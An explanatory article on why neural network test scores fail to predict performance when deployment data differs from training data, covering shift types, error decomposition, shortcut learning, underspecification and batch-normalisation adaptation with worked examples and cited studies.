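# Why a neural network's test results stop holding when runtime data differs from its training and test data

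## What does a test score measured before deployment promise?

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers set the weights by fitting the program to examples rather than by writing rules. Many robots and driverless cars rely on such networks to classify images, locate objects in camera pictures and estimate distances. Before release, the developers measure how often the network gives the right answer on labelled examples that they kept out of training. This test score describes performance on data from one source. Once the system is in use, the data may come from a different season, a different camera or a city with different traffic, and the network's error rate can then climb well above the measured one without any change in the test score.

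Researchers call a difference between runtime data and the data used for training and testing a distribution shift, or dataset shift. Design time covers development, training and testing, up to release. Runtime is everything after release, when the system works on live, unlabelled inputs, so nobody can simply count its errors. How much an operator can conclude about runtime from a design-time score depends on what the score estimates, which depends on how developers divide their data.

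### Training, validation and testing

Suppose developers are building an image classifier. They collect images, and people attach the correct answer, called a label, to each one. The developers then randomly split the labeled images into three parts and use the largest, the training set, to fit the network's weights. The network computes outputs for a batch of training images. A formula called the loss function expresses the mismatch between the outputs and the labels as a single number, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers that number. This cycle repeats many thousands of times.

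Gradient descent does not set everything, so developers must choose the number of layers, the size of each step, when to stop and so on. To do this, they train several candidates and compare them on the second part of the pool, the validation set. Because they keep the candidate that did best there, its validation result is likely to be a little too good, partly through luck. They therefore compute the final score on the remaining part, the test set, which they have not used for fitting or choosing.

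Developers need a separate test set because a network's success on its training images doesn't show that it will succeed on new ones. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* points out that a program can reach perfect accuracy on the training images by storing each one with its label, yet be useless for any other image. Theory offers little help in ruling this out beforehand. General guarantees exist, but the same chapter says that for deep networks they would require perhaps trillions of training examples, although such networks often do well with thousands in practice. Developers therefore test the network on separate data after training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes splitting the data as the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

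If 5% of the images in the pool show night scenes, the random draw makes night scenes about 5% of both the training set and the test set. The same holds for every other property of the pool, including the cameras, the streets, the weeks of weather and the habits of the people who wrote the labels. The pool came from a source, called P here, in which each condition has a certain frequency. The training set and the test set are both samples from P, so P is also the test distribution. This arrangement is right for judging whether the network has learned anything general, because the network cannot succeed on new images by memory or fail on them because the conditions are unfamiliar. But the test cannot include a condition that never entered the pool.

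### The error rate under P and its margin

The error rate under P, written e_P, is the probability that the network answers wrongly on an example drawn at random from P. Nobody can observe e_P directly, since that would take every image the source could ever produce. The test set gives an estimate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of test images, n. This estimate is a sample average, like the average height of a few thousand people used to estimate the average height of a country.

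An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far such an average can stray. If ê is the measured error rate and t any margin, then

P(|ê − e_P| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²),

where the first P stands for probability. Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of being wrong that one will accept, and solve for t:

t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives the margin for held-out data in this form. With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a network misclassifies 2.9% of those images, its error rate under P is between 1.5% and 4.3%, with 95% confidence.

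Hoeffding's margin is conservative because it holds whatever the true error rate is. A normal approximation accounts for the smaller fluctuations at low error rates, and gives a margin of only about a third of a point at 2.9%. The worst case for that approximation is an error rate of 50%, for which *Generalization in Classification* calculates that a one-point margin requires 10,000 images. The chapter gets roughly 15,000 from Hoeffding's inequality, but that figure covers error in only one direction. Covering both directions requires about 18,400. With either method, halving the margin requires four times as many images.

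These figures depend on two conditions. First, the test images must be drawn independently, but robot data often isn't. Ten thousand frames from twenty drives contain long runs of nearly identical pictures, so they carry less information than ten thousand unrelated ones, and the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives. Splitting such frames at random also puts near-duplicates of training images into the test set.

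The other condition is that the developers choose the network without looking at the test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) bases the estimate's validity on this independence, and notes that in practice developers rarely use a held-out set only once. If they fix twenty networks in advance and test them all, they can correct for this by dividing δ by twenty, which widens the margin from 1.4 to 1.8 points. The correction no longer works if they use each network's test score to design the next one. For k networks fixed in advance and n test images, *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives an error on the order of √(log k / n), while a simple strategy of combining networks according to their test scores can bias the estimate by as much as √(k/n). With a hundred networks and 10,000 images, these are about 2 and 10 points, ignoring constant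 factors. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), no formal guarantee remains once there are as many networks as test images.

Reusing a test set seems to do less harm in practice than in the worst case. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* cites replication studies in which popular benchmarks continued to support progress after years of heavy reuse. In any case, reuse is a problem with estimating error on P. It can make the estimate of e_P too low, and a fresh sample from P would correct the estimate.

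The margin covers only sampling error under P, so a fresh sample from P does not help if the robot works in conditions that P does not represent. A million test images would shrink the margin to 0.14 points, but if they all came from summer days, the developers would know the summer error rate very precisely and the winter one no better than before.

### How runtime data can differ

The runtime distribution, Q, describes which inputs and correct answers the system meets in operation and how often. An operator needs to know e_Q, the error rate under Q. The performance gap is e_Q − e_P.

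*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) traces the gap between test and runtime performance in robotics to how developers build and test perception systems. They split one large dataset, so the training and test samples have the same distribution, but a mobile robot moves through a wide range of surroundings that the dataset may not represent. Most networks are also built on the closed-world assumption that every input belongs to one of a fixed set of known categories. A classifier whose categories are car, pedestrian and cyclist divides its confidence among those three, so it labels a horse on the road as one of them. A test set labelled with the same three categories contains no horses, so the test score doesn't reflect this mistake.

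In a 2021 survey, Rahman and colleagues conclude that one cannot carry performance on the test set over to runtime "in a meaningful way". They add that most methods for certifying networks at design time do not scale to the large networks that robots use, and that there are no correct answers at runtime to check the network's outputs against. Better networks alone would not remove the problem they describe, because it lies in the logic of the test rather than in the quality of any particular network. Whether their conclusion holds in full depends on how the runtime data differs from the training and test data.

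Each example pairs an input x with a correct answer y. The probability of a pair can be written as P(x)P(y|x), the probability of the input times the probability of the answer given that input, or as P(y)P(x|y), the probability of the answer times the probability of the input given that answer. Shifts are usually named for which of these factors changes, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines them in these terms.

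In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. Suppose a pavement robot was tested in a dry summer with a few wet days and now works through a rainy autumn. Dark, wet images have become common, but the correct answer for any given image has not changed. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the term to Shimodaira's work of 2000. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes global covariate shift, which affects all inputs, from local covariate shift, which affects only some. For example, rain clouds darken every image, while a low evening sun spoils only those taken facing west.

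In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. If the same robot moves from a business park to a street with a primary school, children make up a much larger share of the people it encounters, though children look as they did in the test data. If the network is more likely to mistake a child for an adult than an adult for a child, its error rate goes up.

Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes it as a change in the definitions of the labels. For example, yellow tape on a warehouse floor might mark an area that robots must not enter at one site and a permitted route at the next. The camera images from the two sites can be identical, so the change can't be detected from the images alone.

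Unseen conditions occur at runtime but are absent from the test data. Examples include a type of vehicle that came onto the market after the data was collected, or mud on the lens if the developers only collected pictures through clean glass. Many unseen conditions formally count as extreme covariate shift, since the frequency of some inputs has risen from zero. They deserve a separate name because the difference between "rare" and "absent" matters so much to what a test score means.

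Label shift can also be covariate shift, depending on whether each image determines its label. A small, blurred figure might be a child or a short adult, and it is more likely to be a child near the school than in the business park. Label shift has therefore changed P(y|x) for this image, which the definition of covariate shift rules out. If every image were clear enough to determine its label, P(y|x) would stay the same, and the extra children would satisfy both definitions. *Environment and Distribution Shift* makes the same point about labels that the input fully determines. To keep the terms separate, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* has to require that P(x|y) change in covariate shift.

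The overlap between covariate shift and label shift matters because their remedies differ. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* argues that, under its assumptions, the two cannot be distinguished by the data alone. An engineer therefore has to use knowledge of how the data comes about. For example, *Environment and Distribution Shift* argues that label shift is often the sensible assumption in medicine because diseases cause symptoms. An engineer who knows that the robot has moved to a street with a school can reason in the same way.

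### Splitting the performance gap

Names for shifts do not show how many errors each one adds. Simple bookkeeping does. Sort all inputs into conditions, such as day and night, and number them k. Let p_k be the share of inputs in condition k under P, and q_k the share under Q. Let r_k be the network's error rate within condition k under P, and r'_k the rate within the same condition under Q. An overall error rate is the average of the rates within conditions, weighted by how often each occurs:

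e_P = Σ p_k r_k and e_Q = Σ q_k r'_k.

Subtract the first from the second, then add and take away Σ q_k r_k. The result is

e_Q − e_P = Σ (q_k − p_k) r_k + Σ q_k (r'_k − r_k).

The first sum is the change of mix, where the network does as well as before in each condition but the bad conditions come up more or less often. The second sum is the change within conditions, such as when the network makes more errors at night than it did on the night images in the test. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula of the same form for medical prediction models, with a covariate part and an outcome part. The test score holds at runtime when both sums are zero or when they cancel each other out.

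A detector is wrong on 2% of day images and 20% of night images. (Each image counts as right or wrong here, but object detectors are usually scored by mean average precision, which is not a plain average over images.) The test data contains 5% night images, so the test error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. The operator then runs the system mostly after dark, with 60% night images, and the error rate rises to 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%. The error rate has more than quadrupled, although the network's weights are unchanged. The entire 9.9-point increase comes from the different mix of images, with day images contributing 1.1 points less to the error rate and night images 11 points more.

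Rahman and colleagues' conclusion is too strong in this case. Anyone who knows the runtime frequencies, and has reason to think that the rates within each condition still hold, can calculate the 12.8% at design time by reweighting the test results. This forecast is less precise than the test score. Only 500 of the 10,000 test images show night scenes, and Hoeffding's margin for 500 images is 6.1 points. Night images now make up 60% of the work, so that margin alone makes the 12.8% uncertain by about 3.6 points in either direction. A test set drawn at random from P gives the most precise estimates for conditions that were common under P, which may be the least important ones after deployment.

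If the night error rate also rises, from 20% in the test to 25% in operation, the overall error rate is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 25% = 15.8%, and the second sum contributes 0.6 × 5 = 3 percentage points. Reweighting could not have predicted those 3 points, because they depend on the 25% rate, which the test never measured.

How much of a gap belongs to each part is to some degree a matter of convention. One could just as well value the change of mix at the runtime error rates and the change within conditions at the test frequencies. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, take a third way. They construct a shared distribution that gives most weight to inputs common under both P and Q, compare the error rates there, and split the change of mix into a step from P to the shared distribution and a step from there to Q. Their method accepts any way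 of sorting the inputs, so it applies to day and night too. For the detector, whose gap is now 12.9 points, the choice makes a considerable difference:

| Way of splitting the 12.9 points | Change of mix | Change within conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mix valued at test error rates, change within conditions at runtime frequencies | 9.9 | 3.0 |
| Mix valued at runtime error rates, change within conditions at test frequencies | 12.65 | 0.25 |
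| Shared distribution | 12.2 | 0.7 |

All three rows have the same total, and none is wrong. A statement such as "most of the drop comes from the new site's lighting" has a definite meaning only under a stated rule for dividing the drop.

The choice of conditions matters at least as much. Suppose that "night" covers lit streets, where the detector errs on 10% of images, and unlit roads, where it errs on 30%. The test had equal numbers of both, so the night error rate was 20%. In operation, three quarters of the night images come from unlit roads, so the rate is 25%. If we separate the images into day, lit night and unlit night, the error rate within each condition is the same as in the test, and the change in mix explains the whole gap. An engineer who records only "day" and "night" will miss this and look for a fault in the camera. However, finer sorting leaves fewer test images in each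 condition, which widens the margin of error.

Averages can also hide a change completely. Singh and colleagues imagine a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, with an accuracy of 85% at one hospital and 83% at another. The two-point difference may not matter clinically, but the model may be far less accurate for some group of patients. The same can happen with the detector. If night images fall to 2% of the total and their error rate rises to 50%, the overall error rate is 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 50% = 2.96%. That is almost the same as the test score, even though a robot that can hit someone now misjudges half the scenes it sees at night.

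Cai and colleagues want the split because different causes need different repairs. Their example is a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. Trained on West Virginia, it is right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland. If Maryland just has more of the kinds of people for whom the model was already less accurate, reweighting the West Virginia data may be enough. If people with the same characteristics have different chances of a job in the two states, the developers need new labels from Maryland or additional information about each person. If Maryland has groups that are rare in West Virginia, someone has to survey them. The method needs at least some labelled data from Q, and it explains a drop that has already happened.

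This calculation can't be completed when a group is missing from the test data. Suppose the detector has its original error rates of 2% by day and 20% by night, and fog makes up 10% of the runtime inputs but none of the test data. The other 90% keep their proportion of day to night, so they contribute 0.36 × 2% + 0.54 × 20%, or about 11.5%, to the total error rate. Fog contributes 10% times its own error rate, about which there is no evidence. The total could therefore be anywhere from about 11.5%, if the detector never errs in fog, to about 21.5%, if it always does. The formula for the gap includes r_k, the error rate on foggy test images, which is undefined because there are no such images. Cai and colleagues state the general restriction that one can compare error rates under P and Q only for inputs that are sufficiently common under both.

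The width of that range, ten points, equals the share of fog among the inputs. Testing on ten million more images from day and night would not narrow it. The developers may also not know the share of fog, or may not have thought of fog at all, in which case they cannot state even the range. However, two hundred independently drawn and labelled fog images would be enough to estimate the error rate in fog to within 9.6 points at 95% confidence. Since fog makes up a tenth of the inputs, this would narrow the fog part of the uncertainty from ten points to about two.

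## Why does a network that passed its test fail on different data?

If the developers collected no images of fog, neither the training set nor the test set contains any, so training did not prepare the network for fog. Its behavior in fog is a by-product of what it learned from clear images.

### What the training objective leaves open

Gradient descent lowers the average loss on the training images, which stands in for the average loss under P. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write this quantity as

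R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where f is the function that the network computes, ℓ is the loss on one example, and E is the average over examples from P. With the inputs sorted into conditions as before, it becomes

R_P(f) = Σ p_k L_k(f),

where p_k is again the share of condition k under P and L_k is the average loss within that condition. If 5% of the images show night scenes, a change to the weights that lowers the night loss by one unit lowers the average by 0.05. The change stops paying off once it raises the day loss by more than 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 units. A unit of loss by day therefore counts nineteen times as much as a unit at night. A large network can often improve on both at once, and then the weighting matters less.

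If p_k is zero, however, L_k drops out of the sum. Two functions that agree on every clear image but give opposite answers in fog then have the same R_P. A real network processes foggy images with the same weights as clear ones, so its answers in fog are not arbitrary, but the loss does not depend on whether those weights work well in fog.

### Shortcuts

A network may also do well under P by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training and test data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-layer network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between object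 and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify pictures by position.

A network could sort the training pictures by at least three rules: shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Any of these rules would pass a test set with the same arrangement, so passing doesn't show which one the network learned. The network's design also affects which shortcuts it can use. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have used position in this way.

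Photographs contain similar links. Most pictures of cows also show grass, and a network that classifies such pictures well may fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Collecting more pictures doesn't necessarily help, because cows spend most of their time on grass. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts.

### A rule based on background and a rule based on shape

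Suppose a warehouse robot has to distinguish people from forklifts, which are equally common. At the site where the developers collected their data, 98% of the people are on a green walkway and 98% of the forklifts are on grey concrete. A rule that uses only the background, labelling objects on green as people and objects on grey as forklifts, is right on 98% of the test images. A rule that uses only the object's shape is right on 90%, because crates hide parts of many objects. At a new site, the whole floor is grey. The background rule labels everything there a forklift, so it misses every person and is right on 50% of the images. The shape rule is still right on 90%.

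Developers who choose by test score will choose the background rule, which leads by eight points. More test images would not change the choice, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is 1.4 points and the background rule is the better rule under P. If a share s of the robot's images comes from the new site, the rule's accuracy is 98 − 48s percent, so it remains the better choice until the new site supplies a sixth of the images.

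The 48-point gap comes entirely from a change of mix, in the sense of the earlier formula. At both sites, the background rule is right exactly when floor and object match, but mismatches have risen from 2% of the images to 50%.

Combining shape and floor colour would not help the network. Suppose that shape misleads in 10% of cases on any floor, and that people and forklifts are equally common. Under P, 98% of people are on the green walkway and a tenth of those look like forklifts, which is 9.8% of all people. Only 2% of forklifts are on the walkway and nine tenths of those look like forklifts, which is 1.8% of all forklifts. An object on the walkway that looks like a forklift is therefore a person in 9.8 out of 11.6 cases, or 84%. By the same calculation, an object on grey concrete that looks like a person is usually a forklift. The combination with the fewest errors under P therefore follows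 the floor whenever the cues conflict, so it makes the same decisions as the background rule. Minimising errors under P brings the network closer to this rule, which fails at the new site.

D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of conflict a structural failure. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was a good predictor of cancer in the collected images, but it would be absent if the network were used before a doctor had examined the patient.

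In about 200 of the warehouse test set's 10,000 images, the floor and object don't match. The background rule gets all of these wrong and the shape rule gets about 180 right, so an engineer could use them to tell which rule the network learned. But they make up only 2% of the score, so the engineer will notice the pattern only after sorting the results by floor. If nobody had left the walkway and no forklift had left the concrete during data collection, the test set would contain no such images.

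### Texture instead of shape

An engineer who looks for a shortcut like the warehouse floor can see it, but other shortcuts are harder to spot because they are part of the object itself. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks recognise objects by their shape or their surface texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer to give one object the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images and had people and four convolutional networks assign them to 16 categories. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes.

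Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people gave the shape in 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used network with fifty layers, gave the texture in 77.9%, and the other three networks did so in 57.1% to 82.8%. All four networks had correctly classified the original objects and textures, so they could recognise the shapes when nothing conflicted with them.

To find out where the preference for texture came from, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which largely preserved the shapes but made texture useless as a guide to the class. When trained on the repainted images, ResNet-50 went by shape in 81% of cases, up from 22% when trained on the original photographs. Since the network's design was the same, the training data must have caused the change.

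The ordinary ImageNet task requires very little information about shape. A modified network whose features covered only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its five highest-scoring answers for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. When it was trained and tested on repainted images, this fell to 10.0%.

The ResNet-50 trained on repainted images was also more accurate than the standard version under almost every distortion the researchers tried, except blurring. Shape may not have been the reason, because the repainting also varied the colours and fine detail. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard version, so developers choosing by the usual test score would have rejected it. Robustness to distortion does not have to lower that score, though, because a version trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on photographs reached 76.7%.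 The four original networks are designs from 2012 to 2015, so their percentages may not apply to later ones.

### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a shortcut in medical data in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on other patients from those two hospitals and on the Indiana patients.

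The network had an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.931 at the hospitals that had supplied the training data and 0.815 in Indiana. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Differences between the two training hospitals account for much of the network's AUC of 0.931. Ranking the X-rays only by hospital, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH one, gives an AUC of 0.861. The network achieved 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. The researchers also trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of the image were enough by themselves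 to identify the hospital.

That a network can recognise the hospital does not prove that it uses the hospital to predict pneumonia. The researchers therefore varied how useful the hospital was as a clue. They put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and always with 5% pneumonia overall, but divided the cases between the hospitals in different proportions. They trained a network on each group:

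| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospitals had equal disease rates, knowing the hospital didn't help predict the disease, and the two AUCs were almost the same. Sorting by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76 with the most unequal rates. As the hospital became a better predictor of the disease, the test AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell. Because the researchers set the rates themselves and kept the group sizes constant, the experiment is good evidence that the link between hospital and disease inflated the test scores.

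The evidence for harm in Indiana is weaker. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the 95% intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. The network trained on all the available X-rays from both hospitals also did at least as well in Indiana as networks trained on one hospital's X-rays, which reached 0.725 and 0.756. Its large performance gap came mostly from a test score, 0.931, that was too high. A hospital that bought the network because of that score would still have got worse performance than it expected.

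### Equal test scores and different networks

In the warehouse, the background rule had the higher test score. Often several rules have the same score, as with the stars and moons, so the test scores can't be used to choose between them. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on held-out data from P.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D the average number of days a person is infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Case counts from this period determine β − 1/D but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both pairs fit the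 early counts equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, which is 30% for the first pair and less than 5% for the second. They found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

A neural network has millions of adjustable values instead of two, and gradient descent starts from random ones. A number called the seed determines these random values. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They tested the copies on ordinary held-out photographs, on distorted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in varied positions and settings.

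| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Accuracy on pixelated images varied more than twenty times as much between networks as accuracy on the ordinary test. The correlation between ordinary test accuracy and accuracy on the distorted images was too weak to distinguish from zero, so the ordinary score was little help in finding the better networks. Networks with similar overall scores also made different mistakes. On average, two of them disagreed on 16% of the ImageNet photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet photographs.

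The networks differed only in their seed, so this experiment shows that an arbitrary choice can change performance outside P while leaving the test score the same. But the choice of seed explains only a small part of the drop. Mean accuracy fell by 56 points on pixelated images, and a network two standard deviations above the mean would still have been right on fewer than 25% of them. Most of the loss must come from something all 50 networks share. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed produces only some of the networks that would fit the data, so their method probably understates the problem.

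The seed can also affect how strongly a network relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 agreed well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers also measured whether each version rated sentences about a profession as more similar to sentences about a woman or to sentences about a man. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

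Their medical results are more mixed. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of such images is unlikely to explain this (p = 0.007). Ten networks for classifying skin conditions seemed to differ systematically on one skin type (p = 0.03), but their variation on another was consistent with sampling noise. The authors describe the skin results as exploratory.

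### Outputs far from the training data

Shortcuts and seeds affect which features a network uses. A network's output far from its training data also depends on the kind of function it can compute. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a single input x and one layer of such units, the network computes

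f(x) = c + Σ a_j max(0, w_j x + b_j).

Each unit contributes a line with one bend, at x = −b_j/w_j, where the unit switches on or off. Beyond the last bend, no unit switches. Each unit that is on contributes a_j(w_j x + b_j) and the others contribute nothing, so the function is a straight line there.

We can't tell from this argument how far away the last bend is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output becomes almost straight very soon after the training data ends. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the outputs outside the training range, along directions leading away from the origin. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that, for a two-layer network with infinitely many units and infinitesimally small training steps, the slope in any direction approaches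 a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. In their experiments, ordinary networks of various depths and widths behaved the same way.

A straight line is a poor continuation of most curves. Suppose a network that predicts a vehicle's braking distance from its speed was trained only on speeds up to 5 metres per second. At a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the true distance is v²/10, which is 2.5 metres at the edge of the training range. If the network continues from there in a straight line with the curve's slope at that point, it predicts 12.5 metres at a speed of 15 metres per second, but the true distance is 22.5 metres.

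Xu and colleagues tested their explanation by varying both the function that the networks had to learn and the range of the training data, though in small artificial tasks. The networks extrapolated well when the true function was linear and the training data covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when the training data restricted some inputs to negative values or held one constant. The researchers suggest that this partly explains why shortcuts are harmful. If camels appear only in deserts, the training data lacks some combinations of features, so it does not cover every direction, as reliable extrapolation requires.

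Networks often behave differently on images. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that a network's outputs tend to move towards a constant as its inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best answer one could give without seeing the input, which for a classifier means the class frequencies in the training set. If half of the training images show cars, 30% pedestrians and 20% cyclists, the classifier's probabilities for an increasingly noisy image would approach 50%, 30% and 20%. It would then label almost all very noisy images as cars, though without much confidence.

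Kang and colleagues observed this trend in eight image and text datasets and with three loss functions. They measured the size of each shift by training a small classifier to distinguish the shifted data from the original training data. The more easily it could do so, the closer the main network's outputs were to the constant. The evidence is mainly correlational, and there were exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network. The researchers say they cannot yet predict when the trend will hold.

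They proposed an explanation based on what happens between layers. A layer multiplies the features it receives, φ(x), by a matrix of weights W and adds a set of constants b. The researchers observed that unfamiliar inputs tended to produce features that aligned less well with W, so Wφ(x) became smaller from layer to layer. The output then depended mostly on the constants, which alone gave roughly the best answer possible without any input. The measurements fit this explanation, but the researchers did not alter the size of the features to test whether the outputs would change as expected.

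The researchers did change the loss. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible decision about an image: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always naming the same class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant answer is to decline. As predicted, the network declined more often as the researchers added noise to the images. This supports the claim that outputs move towards the best constant answer, but it does not test whether shrinking features cause that movement.

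The findings of Xu and colleagues and Kang and colleagues are compatible because they concern different kinds of change. Xu and colleagues let the input grow without limit, whereas the theory of Kang and colleagues keeps the input's length within a fixed bound. In a ReLU network without added constants, doubling the input exactly doubles the output, but an input of ordinary size whose features line up badly with the weights can produce an output near zero. Pixel values have a maximum, so noise and fog are probably closer to the bounded case. A speed reading above the training range is closer to the unbounded case, and if the network is a classifier, its confidence can grow with its outputs. A robot that combines camera images with speed readings could be subject to both effects.

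### Averages stored from the training data

Many image networks also carry a record of P into operation. Batch normalisation is a step that keeps the numbers passing between layers within a standard range. For each feature z, it subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ:

z' = (z − μ)/σ.

During training, the network calculates μ and σ from the current batch of images. In operation, it normally uses stored values averaged over the training set.

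A feature might have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on the training images. If fog reduces the contrast so that the mean falls to 2 and the standard deviation to 1, normalising with the stored values gives the feature a mean of (2 − 4)/2 = −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Assuming the values follow a normal distribution, a ReLU placed next would pass on about half of them in clear weather but only 2.3% in fog. (Real layers also apply a learned scale and offset, which this example leaves out.) The later layers then receive almost nothing from this feature, even if it still distinguishes one object from another. Replacing the stored 4 and 2 with 2 and 1 makes the ReLU pass on about half the values again, without labels or changes to the weights.

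In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tried this replacement on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of distortion at five levels of severity. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The network classifies about 76% of undistorted photographs correctly, so re-estimating the averages recovered roughly three tenths of the lost accuracy. Since the researchers changed only these stored values, the result shows that the mismatch caused part of the drop. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) also reports that the technique makes networks considerably more robust to distortion.

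A few images are enough for most of the gain. With batches of eight, accuracy was already 48.6%. Estimates from so few images are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues blend them with the stored values:

μ = (N μ_s + n μ_t)/(N + n),

where μ_s is the stored mean, μ_t is the mean of the n new images, and N sets how much weight the stored mean keeps. With N = 16, even one new image improved the result. Applying this on a robot would require some care, because its last 32 frames might all show the same corridor. Their mean would then reflect the corridor as well as the fog.

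Re-estimation works only when many images have shifted in the same way. When Schneider and colleagues mixed all the distortions together, it reduced the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. On ObjectNet, the error rate fell from 78.2% to 76.0%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because ResNet-50 fails on them, the error rate stayed above 99%. The benefit also disappeared for networks that had first trained on billions of other images.

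Removing batch normalisation does not solve the problem either. Schneider and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-50 without it and compared them using a corruption score, on which lower is better and AlexNet, an older network, scores 100. The two versions scored 72.0 and 72.4, slightly better than the standard network with stored averages (76.7) but much worse than the same network with re-estimated averages (62.2). The researchers infer that networks without batch normalisation have a similar mismatch, but that it is spread through their weights, where it is harder to correct. They also conclude that the features a network relies on often survive distortions such as blur and noise. For ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, they think the main problem is which features the network learned to use, and new averages cannot change that.

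## How large are the measured gaps?

To measure a performance gap, researchers test a trained network on labelled data from a new source, without changing its weights, and compare the result with its original test score. A drop is easiest to explain when the two sources are very similar, because few differences could have caused it.

### ImageNet's test set, made a second time

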